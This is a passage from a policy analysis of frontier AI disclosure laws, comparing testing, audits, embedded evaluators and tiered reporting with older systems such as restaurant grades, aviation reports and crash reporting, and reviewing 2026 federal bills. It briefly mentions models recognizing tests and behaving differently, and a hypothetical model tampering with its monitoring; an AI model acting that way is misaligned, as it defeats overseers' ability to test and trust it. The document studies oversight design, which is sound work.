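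Officials are more likely to catch a false report if they can test the model many times. Suppose a company reports that its model can't complete a certain hacking task, but the model succeeds 5% of the time. Officials who make ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of seeing a success. With 50 attempts, the chance is about 92%. A government that gets a model for one afternoon may miss something that a week of testing would reveal. Models also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently, so a reassuring result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

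Testing can check what a model does, but not whether a company followed its own procedures. If a developer says that an expert reviewed 80% of the changes to its training process, officials need to see the records or interview the staff to check the claim. Governments should therefore use both tests and audits.

The Assembly committee's analysis quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling in June 2026 for mandatory testing of models above a computation threshold. A qualified third party would test them for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. Amodei also wants authorities to be able to block or reverse a release, which would go well beyond checking whether a company's statements are true.

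### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have promised closer checks than any American law requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Unlike an annual auditor, evaluators who stay inside a company can see a test result before anyone decides how to describe it, and could point out a misleading passage in a confidential summary before the company files it. But they may come to depend on the company for access and grow friendly with its staff. A company that accepts evaluators voluntarily can also end the arrangement or restrict what they examine, as OpenAI did with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

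There is little public evidence so far of how Anthropic or OpenAI has carried out its pledge. If the companies put specific promises about embedded evaluators in their SB 53 frameworks, California's attorney general could sue them for breaking those promises, at least until they revised the frameworks.

The most important promise would be to let evaluators publish their disagreements, because an evaluator who can complain only to the company gives the public little reason to believe what the company publishes. Anthropic's June proposal would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential information but generally leave them free to criticize a company's risk report or its conduct during the review.

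## What older disclosure and reporting systems achieved

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. Other industries have had safety disclosure systems for decades, and five of those systems have produced enough evidence to be worth comparing.

| System | Who discloses | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurant grades, from 1998 | Restaurants, using grades from county inspectors | Everyone | A grade card in the window |
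| Toxics Release Inventory, from 1987 | Industrial plants | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then everyone | Each plant's estimated releases |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, from 1976 | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers | NASA | A selection of reports without names |
| Summary reports on medical devices, until 2019 | Manufacturers | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Almost nothing until the program ended |
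| Standing order on automated driving, from 2021 | Carmakers and operators | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Crash reports with company redactions |

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had checked kitchens for years, but restaurants hadn't displayed the results in their windows.

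In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used inspection results, tax records and hospital admissions to study the introduction of restaurant hygiene grade cards. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had not depended on hygiene scores before the cards, but afterward a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. Hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20%. This last figure made the study famous because more lenient inspectors could have raised the scores, but leniency would not have reduced hospitalizations.

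Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the illness result doesn't hold up and that officials or commentators had cited it in 61% of the policy debates identified in the paper.

The original estimate compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the cards:

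*effect = change in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California*

Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, to remove trends unrelated to food. This method works only if, without the cards, Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as the comparison areas. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that Los Angeles would not have. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before grading began, and illness then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

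They also found a flaw in the statistical model, which assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. The estimated effect of mandatory grading from 1995 to 1999 shrinks once the model allows separate trends, especially if the count includes campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study left out.

| Illnesses counted | Original model | Model with separate trends |
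|---|---|---|
| Jin and Leslie's selection | About 27% fewer hospitalizations | About 18% fewer |
| The same, plus campylobacter | About 26% fewer | About 10% fewer, which could be chance |

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They found a pronounced decline compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules may have improved restaurants in neighboring counties too. Such an effect could explain part of the drop around 1998, but not the part that began before the cards existed.

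Evidence from New York City, which began posting restaurant inspection grades in 2010, is also mixed. *Restaurant inspection letter grades and salmonella infections, New York, New York, USA* (2018) found that salmonella infections fell 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. When the city is compared with a weighted mix of other places instead, the drop is too small to distinguish from chance.

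Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on revenue and inspection scores, and there is other evidence that diners respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting San Francisco's scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants cut it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get another. The scores themselves are not always reliable. The Transparency Policy Project describes some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

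### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, American manufacturing plants above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law doesn't limit the releases, but the reported total fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited the publicity. Reported releases have continued to fall, including by 21% between 2014 and 2023, according to the EPA (2025).

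Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so researchers can't compare plants' behavior before and after the inventory began. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) instead linked oil refineries' reports to data on their production and spending on pollution control. The refineries had become cleaner, and they had not simply switched to unlisted chemicals. But much of the improvement was a side effect of ordinary regulation, because equipment that refineries installed to meet legal limits on other air pollutants also reduced their toxic releases.

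Earlier studies had found that share prices fell when the EPA published a company's figures. Bui found no significant effect for oil companies after accounting for the release of every company's figures on the same day. She concluded that the inventory reduced pollution most likely because state and local governments used the data to regulate polluters. Refineries in states with their own targets for reducing toxic releases polluted less.

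The reported decline may also overstate the real one. Companies estimate their own releases, and the EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants at a time. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the readings did not always show similar reductions. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those releases accurately.

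Reporting thresholds also distort the total. Suppose a plant must report a chemical if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. It cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, and its releases fall 6%, from 1,000 pounds to about 940. Because the plant no longer has to report, its releases appear to have fallen to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that effects of this kind could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. A developer that kept a training run just below 10^26 operations would disappear from the AI figures in the same way.

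Some members of the public did use the data. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that house prices fell by 2–3% in affected areas after power plants and other industries joined the inventory in 1998. But a homebuyer who avoids a polluted neighborhood doesn't necessarily give the plant a reason to pollute less.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against disclosure laws in the paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They write mainly about documents meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar decisions, such as loan terms and medical consent forms. For these to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to explain it clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. If each step succeeded 70% of the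 time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 17% of the time.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that disclosures accumulate. Nobody could read all the documents that the law entitles them to, so each new one leaves people less attention for the rest. Legislators keep adding disclosure requirements because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than other rules. These requirements can take the place of regulation that would do more good.

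One reply is that disclosure can work even if most people ignore it. George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman concluded in a 2014 review that disclosure often barely affects the people who receive it but significantly changes the behavior of those who must provide it, for better or worse. Ryan Bubb replied in a 2015 review of the book that the best design for disclosure remains an open question, so it is too early to give up on it. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when it is simple and reaches people as they make a decision. But their main model was the Los Angeles grades, and the evidence for those is now much weaker.

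*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reviews several environmental disclosure laws and finds that they largely fail to persuade people or change markets in ways that improve the environment. The most promising laws gave someone a legal means of acting on the information, which fits Bui's finding about state regulators.

The problem of too many documents hardly applies to safety frameworks, because only about a dozen companies publish them and the intended readers include specialists paid to study them. The concern that disclosure replaces stronger regulation is more serious. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel less pressure to return to the subject, although SB 53 didn't displace a stricter law, because Governor Newsom had already vetoed one.

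### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program to collect reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA took over the job. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA can't use a report as evidence against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but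 it waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and a few other conditions are met.

NASA has received more than two million reports. Its analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, read them for urgent hazards and send alerts to whoever can fix the problem, such as the FAA or an airport. NASA also publishes a searchable database of reports and a monthly newsletter so that pilots can learn from each other's mistakes.

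The system clearly gets people to report, but nobody has shown how many accidents it prevents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, for many reasons. After the 1974 crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. NASA asks recipients of its alerts how they responded, so it can learn whether a warning led to a repair, but not whether the repair prevented a crash. The reports also don't measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. Reports about a runway might increase because it has become more dangerous or because someone has encouraged pilots to file them.

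### Medical device reports that doctors couldn't see

Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. The agency puts most of these reports in a public database, which doctors and researchers search for safety problems. Starting in the late 1990s, it let some companies send periodic summaries of problems it considered well understood instead of reporting each one separately. This saved officials from reading thousands of near-identical reports, but the summaries did not appear in the public database.

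Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that companies had filed at least 1.1 million incidents through the program since 2016. For surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, the public database showed fewer than 100 incidents for 2016, while the summaries covered nearly 10,000. One surgeon whose stapler jammed during an operation searched the public database and found little sign of a wider problem.

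The FDA warned doctors about staplers that month, citing about 41,000 reports between 2011 and March 2018. A later count, which included the summaries and covered nine more months, came to nearly 110,000. The agency ended the program and released data on 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. In 2021, it moved staplers for internal use out of its lowest-risk category, which had let companies sell them without FDA review.

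No controlled study shows how much the secrecy harmed patients, and many of the hidden reports described malfunctions that hurt nobody. The FDA might also have been preparing to act on staplers. But it had held the summaries for years, and it had far more expertise in medical devices than California's emergency office has in AI. The case suggests that an expert agency can receive a warning and still respond slowly when nobody outside the agency can see the warning. The secrecy also kept the warning from surgeons, who could have chosen another stapler or prepared for a failure without waiting for the FDA.

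### Crash reports from automated cars

The NHTSA's standing order of June 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving fully automated cars, or driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. In 2025, the agency extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. The agency publishes the reports, but companies could ask it to withhold the software version, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla routinely did so, which made it hard for outsiders to understand why its cars crashed.

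The agency could still read the full reports. In October 2024, it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four reports of crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, one of which killed a pedestrian. The pattern would have been hard to notice if each crash had appeared only in a local police file.

The first ten months of data included 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them involving Teslas. This doesn't show that Teslas were more dangerous, because the agency didn't collect mileage and Tesla had more of these cars on the road than its competitors. Tesla's cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers learned of crashes only if a customer complained. A company that was better at detecting crashes could therefore look less safe.

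The data is much more useful when combined with mileage. In 2023, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compared the company's crash reports with the miles its cars had driven. They estimated that in 7.1 million miles of driving, the cars' injury crash rate was 85% below a benchmark for human drivers. Waymo has an interest in that result, but outsiders can check its crashes against the public list.

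The order has also exposed a false report. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the agency left out the dragging. The company paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. In this case there was a victim and video, but if an AI model misbehaved inside a company's own network, there might be no evidence outside the company to show that its report was misleading.

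As with aviation, no study has isolated the order's effect on the number of crashes. The order has most clearly helped regulators find patterns across companies and start investigations sooner.

### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C hygiene grade, but people can't protect themselves from a biological weapon by choosing another chatbot. Public AI disclosures therefore depend more on readers with some power over the company, such as large customers, legislators and attorneys general. The toxics inventory suggests that disclosure can work through such readers if they have laws they can use. SB 53 lets the attorney general enforce a company's framework, but only the promises the company has made in it.

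A capable reader is even more important for confidential reports. NASA can recruit retired pilots who know from experience what a bad approach is like. The AI equivalent would be retired people who have trained frontier models, but there are few of them. Because there are so few developers, officials would at least not need to save time as the FDA did. Under Kolt and colleagues' criteria, recipients must be motivated to respond to reports as well as able to understand them, and the stapler case shows why motivation matters.

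Aviation's protection for people who report candidly is harder to transfer to AI. NASA protects individual pilots and controllers, while reports under AI laws mostly come from companies. A system for individual AI engineers could work more like aviation's, but an engineer may fear the employer more than the regulator. Removing names also works better in aviation because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. If only six people at an AI company knew that a model had tampered with its monitoring, their managers could probably guess who had reported it.

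Companies would be hard to keep anonymous too, which leaves safe harbors as the main way to encourage them to be candid.

Frontier AI also lacks a common unit of measurement. Restaurants have a hygiene score and factories report pounds of chemicals, and even those figures have proved unreliable. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI has no rigorous science of evaluation yet. Two developers can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because one gives it more time or better tools. A standard form could at least require both to state these conditions.

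To compare incident counts fairly, officials need to know how much each developer's systems were used, just as they need mileage to compare car crashes. Suppose one developer reports 20 serious incidents in 10 million hours of agent activity and another reports 5 in 1 million hours. The first has four times as many incidents, but its rate is 2 per million hours, compared with 5 for the second. If companies consider their hours commercially sensitive, officials could collect them confidentially and publish only the rates.

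Better measurement would also give companies more reason to manipulate it. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that public report cards for heart surgery left patients worse off because hospitals became more selective about whom they treated. A developer judged on its test scores could similarly avoid the hardest tests. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that Leslie gave a related warning about his own restaurant study, saying that health insurers might change their behavior to get the best grade even if the grading criteria weren't ideal for them.

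Eventually publishing reports should be easier for AI than for medical devices, because officials would have few reports to edit. In aviation and automated driving, agencies publish useful incident data without releasing everything they receive.

### Measuring an effect when disasters are rare

Even if an AI disclosure law worked, that would be hard to prove. While planning an experiment with restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, Ho and colleagues found that hospitalizations for food poisoning varied so much from year to year that they would struggle to detect even a 20% drop. AI catastrophes, as the state laws define them, are far rarer than food poisoning, so a drop in their number would be even harder to detect.

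Suppose a law halves the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of a decade without one rises from about 82% to about 90%. Ten quiet years would be almost as likely without the law as with it, so legislators would learn very little from them about whether the law works.

The laws also leave researchers without a good comparison group. Jin and Leslie could compare Los Angeles with places that had no grade cards, even if they chose the wrong places. But California, New York and Illinois regulate largely the same companies, and a developer is unlikely to train a safer model for one state than for another.

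Researchers will have to study what companies do instead, such as whether they run the tests they promised and how quickly they fix a known weakness. They could compare the same company before and after a new duty begins. Illinois's audits allow this comparison because they don't start until 2028. But it requires earlier figures, which nobody collected for the toxics inventory. To learn whether the audits changed anything, officials need to start recording developers' practices in 2027 at the latest.

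## Deciding who receives what

NASA and the highway safety agency publish part of the information they receive and hold back the rest. Tiered disclosure makes this division in advance by setting how much detail each recipient gets about the same matter. A law could require a company to publish the conclusion of a safety test, send the method to a regulator, and show the raw records to an auditor.

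### The Seoul commitment

Leading AI companies accepted this idea in May 2024, in the seventh of the commitments they made at a summit in Seoul. They promised to be open with the public about how they carried out their other commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share the details they couldn't publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate" (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*).

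This is stricter than the state laws in one respect. A company has to weigh the commercial harm of publishing against the benefit to society, while the states' rules require only that a redaction be necessary to protect the company's secret. But the companies do the weighing themselves, and "as appropriate" lets them tell a government very little.

### What to share before training

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, considers what companies should share before a model exists. He lists eight kinds of information:

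- when training will start and end
- how much computation it will use
- what the training data contains, such as biological sequences
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it may approach a danger threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how large it is and what powers it
- how the company protects the cluster and the model from theft or sabotage
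- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

His answer is clearest for testing and security. Companies can publish who will test a model, since they usually reveal this after training anyway. They should publish only enough about security to confirm that they are meeting their commitments, and give the government the details. For most of the other items, he describes the benefits and drawbacks of publication but does not say whether the benefits are greater. For example, publishing an end date for training would help schools and job centers prepare, but it would also help rivals guess when a new model is coming.

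An office that receives all this information can check the answers against each other. Suppose a company says it will train a model for 100 days on a cluster that sustains 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run would use about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If the company also says the model will stay below the 10^26 threshold, officials know at least one of its answers is wrong.

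Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already have this information when they plan a training run. The state laws don't require companies to report it, but the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have collected some of it.

### Government, rivals and independent experts

Kolt and colleagues divide information by subject:

| Information | Government | Participating developers | Independent experts |
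|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment, such as planned training runs, training methods and expected uses | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms, such as test results, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations, such as safeguards, monitoring and security standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An incident report would describe what a model did but not how the company built it. Rivals and experts could receive some reports without the company's name, while the government would know who had filed them.

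These categories overlap, as the paper acknowledges. A method that makes a model safer may also make it a better product, so it could count as either development or mitigation. The paper's appendix on biology shows why the choice matters. It would give a list of biological training data only to the government, but would give rivals and experts the results of dangerous-capability tests, including details of how testers modified the model. The second part seems too generous, because those details could help a rival, or a thief who broke into the rival's systems, bring out the same capability. Rivals mainly need to know which capability to test for.

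Developers would receive information from others only if they contribute their own. Suppose ten developers each know about one flaw. Learning about another developer's flaw is worth $1 million, and contributing costs $3 million in staff time and business risk.

| | Gain from contributing | Gain from staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives the reports, and the other nine contribute | $6 million | $9 million |
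| Only contributors receive the reports, and the other nine contribute | $6 million | Nothing |
| Only contributors receive the reports, and two others contribute | A loss of $1 million | Nothing |

Without the reciprocity rule, each company does better by staying silent, and if they all do, nobody learns anything. The rule fixes this only if enough companies take part. In this example, joining is worthwhile for a company only if more than three others contribute. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that developers commit to the scheme together. Each could pay a deposit and get it back gradually by participating in good faith.

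Sharing reports only with companies that contribute their own excludes some that may badly need a warning. If a flaw could let someone misuse many companies' models, the public is safer when every developer hears about it, including those that contributed nothing. A sensible compromise would be to send urgent warnings to every developer and routine reports only to contributors. The restriction would matter less if reporting were mandatory, because every company the law covers would have to contribute.

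Sharing between rivals also raises competition concerns. Belfield thinks that publishing commercially sensitive information or giving it to a government should not violate competition law, but competitors who exchange it privately could face problems. He suggests limiting the exchange to what is necessary, or passing the information through a third party or a government.

### One test result, four recipients

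Suppose a developer finds that a model it hasn't released gives meaningful help with a dangerous biological task. A well-designed tiered system might handle the result like this:

| Recipient | What it receives | When | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The result, the test method, the safeguards and a list of who can use the model; dangerous details go only to specialists | Within three days | Repeat the test, alert a health or security agency, and restrict the model if the law allows |
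| Auditor | Access to the full test records at the company | Within two weeks | Check that the company reported the result accurately and followed its framework |
| Rival developers | A general warning about the ability, without the company's name or methods | Once officials have confirmed the result | Test their own models and strengthen their safeguards |
| Public | The conclusion, the danger threshold the model crossed and the main safeguards | At release, or after six months if the model is still in-house | Compare the company's conduct with its promises, and press it or legislators to do more |

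The government hears first because it can help protect the model from theft. Rivals hear only after the result is confirmed, so that they don't spend weeks investigating a mistake. Publishing immediately could show thieves which company to attack before that company has improved its security. The six-month limit prevents a company from keeping the result secret indefinitely by never releasing the model.

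Officials should also receive everything that the auditor, the company's rivals and the public receive. Otherwise, a company could describe the same result as serious in its confidential report and as minor on its website without anyone noticing.

Under current laws, the news would spread much more slowly. In California, this result would not be a critical safety incident, because the model has not hurt or deceived anyone. Officials might learn of it from the next quarterly summary, up to three months later, which could be too brief to explain the test. In Europe, the full model report is due only when the company releases the model there. Starting in 2028, an Illinois auditor could see the records, but perhaps not until the next annual audit. None of these laws provides a warning to rival developers.

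### Turning reports into public knowledge

Some confidential information can become public later. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must write an annual anonymized report for the governor and legislature on the critical safety incidents that developers had to report under SB 53. This should give the public its first official overview of such incidents. State officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, so the first report may leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

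Even an anonymous description of an incident might identify the company, so the office could publish the number of incidents immediately and hold back the descriptions until it can group several together. It could also ask companies for permission to name them. OpenAI and Anthropic might have little reason to refuse for incidents they have already announced.

A law can instead tie publication to an event. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, covers models that companies first release under confidentiality agreements for security reasons. A developer could delay its public transparency report if it sent the report to the Commerce Department by the time of that release. It would have to publish the report once it released the model without those restrictions.

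This approach could suit a model that finds software vulnerabilities, because trusted organizations might need time to fix the flaws before attackers learned what the model could do. But the bill sets no final deadline. If a company offered a model confidentially for two years and then replaced it, the public might never see the report. A fixed deadline, extended only if officials agreed that the danger remained, would close this gap.

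### Federal proposals in 2026

Members of Congress have proposed very different combinations of recipients. The White House chose voluntary access to models.

| Measure | Main recipients | What they would receive |
|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | The public | Information about how companies train and test the largest models |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | The public, federal and state regulators, and licensed auditors | Safety frameworks and risk results; incident reports; access to company records |
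| FRONTIER Act, July text | The public, the Commerce Department, state attorneys general who opt in, and auditors | Frameworks and transparency reports; incident reports and internal-use summaries; access to company records |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department, then congressional leaders | Incident reports |
| Anthropic's June proposal | An outside evaluator, then the public | Unredacted risk reports and access to models; the evaluator's own review |
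| Executive order of June 2 | Federal agencies | Access to new models, if the company agrees |

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in March, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write publication rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), the bill's lead sponsor, Representative Don Beyer, wants companies to reveal how they train and test models without giving away their "secret sauce". Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, says companies may be wary of letting the agency write the rules while critics accuse it of becoming politicized. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation says the bill is mostly a way to create more lawsuits, a risk that is greatest for disclosures about training data.

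Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the much broader Great American AI Act on June 4. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish safety frameworks and risk results, and that licensed auditors would check their compliance every six months. Companies would report incidents to federal and state regulators within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

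The sponsors later split up the draft. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

### How the FRONTIER Act divides information

The July text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive confidential reports. This official would get quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, as California does. A company would need the official's agreement to choose a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The official would also have to review each report a developer filed, apparently including the summaries. California's law does not require review of the summaries.

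A company that redacted a framework or transparency report would have to send the official the full text. This would let a regulator see what the public couldn't, which none of the state laws guarantees.

The bill also covers more incidents than SB 53. Loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorized access to its weights would count even if nobody was hurt. Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control. As under New York's rule, a report would have been due by July 23, the day the sponsors introduced the bill.

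The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed outside evaluator to judge whether the frameworks and safeguards were good enough. At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first.

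In the biology example, the evaluator would have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that the new result undermined its earlier findings. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Unlike California's emergency office, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if the company used it only internally. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of every order and publish the final ones, with redactions.

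The bill defines a large developer as one with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years. This would cover some well-funded laboratories that fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold, but would exclude those with almost no revenue. The thresholds for very large developers are $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

Rival developers would still receive only what the public sees, plus any warnings officials chose to send. The bill's exemption from federal public-records requests covers evaluators' reports but not incident reports or internal-use summaries, which officials could withhold only under an existing exemption. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these documents, but the federal exemption wouldn't protect their copies.

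### Status after the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

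Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. By late November, Trahan had published a summary of her version but not the full text, so the July text is the best guide to how the system would work in detail. The next bill may differ in important ways.

### Voluntary access under the June executive order

President Trump's order of June 2 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as the reporter Allison Mollenkamp noted when the June draft came out. The reviews let officials test a model themselves, but a developer can decline to take part when it has an alarming result, which is when officials most need access. Voluntary access would work better alongside mandatory reports, which officials could use to decide which models to ask to test.

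### What overriding state laws would do

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. The June draft would have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies develop AI models. The FRONTIER Act's July text covers a narrower subject but has no expiry date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk.

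On November 19, Trahan proposed replacing this with a federal minimum, or "floor", that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The choice between the two would affect each recipient differently:

| Recipient | Current state laws | July text | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Frameworks and transparency reports | Similar federal documents | States could require more |
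| Government | State offices receive reports directly | Commerce receives them; state attorneys general can opt in | States could keep stricter reporting duties |
| Auditors | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Annual federal audits, plus more frequent reviews of very large developers | States could require stricter audits |
| Rival developers | No required reports | None, and states could not require them | States could probably require them |

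The July text could also leave a gap between the state and federal systems. If it had become law on March 1, 2027, the ban on state obligations would have taken effect immediately, but Commerce would have had until late August to open its incident-reporting system, and companies would not have had to publish federal frameworks until March 2028. Until then, companies would probably have left their existing frameworks online, but states might have been unable to punish them for violating those frameworks.

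The size of this gap would depend on what "new" means. A court might read it to cover only obligations states adopt after the federal law, which would leave SB 53 in force. But Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors may have intended the July text to replace them too. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over the word by naming the laws it wants to override and keeping them in force until the federal duties begin.

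The public and state officials could also lose protection against false statements. SB 53's ban covers confidential summaries as well as published documents, while the FRONTIER Act's main ban covers only knowingly false statements in transparency reports. Another federal law makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency, but it wouldn't cover a misleading blog post or a false statement made carelessly.

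Overriding future state laws could affect bills like one in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator there, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back. The July text would block the bill's main requirements, while a federal floor would allow any that were stricter than the federal ones.

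Supporters of a single national rule worry about the cost of conflicting laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. Like Perault's cost argument, this is weaker against frontier safety laws, which don't apply to most small businesses. The three states' laws are also very similar.

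Opponents say states can respond faster than Congress. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling".

Congress could cut much of the paperwork without taking away the states' powers. A developer could file one incident report with the Commerce Department, which would forward it to every state entitled to see it. The FRONTIER Act's opt-in already does something similar, but only for attorneys general. California's emergency office and New York's new AI office would need access too, since those states chose them to receive the reports.

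A federal floor would also need a test for which state laws are "more protective". California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, which is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, but SB 53 has a broader ban on false statements. A court comparing the two laws as a whole would have no obvious way to weigh a shorter deadline against a broader ban. Comparing one duty at a time would be easier, and developers would then have to meet the federal deadline and obey California's ban.
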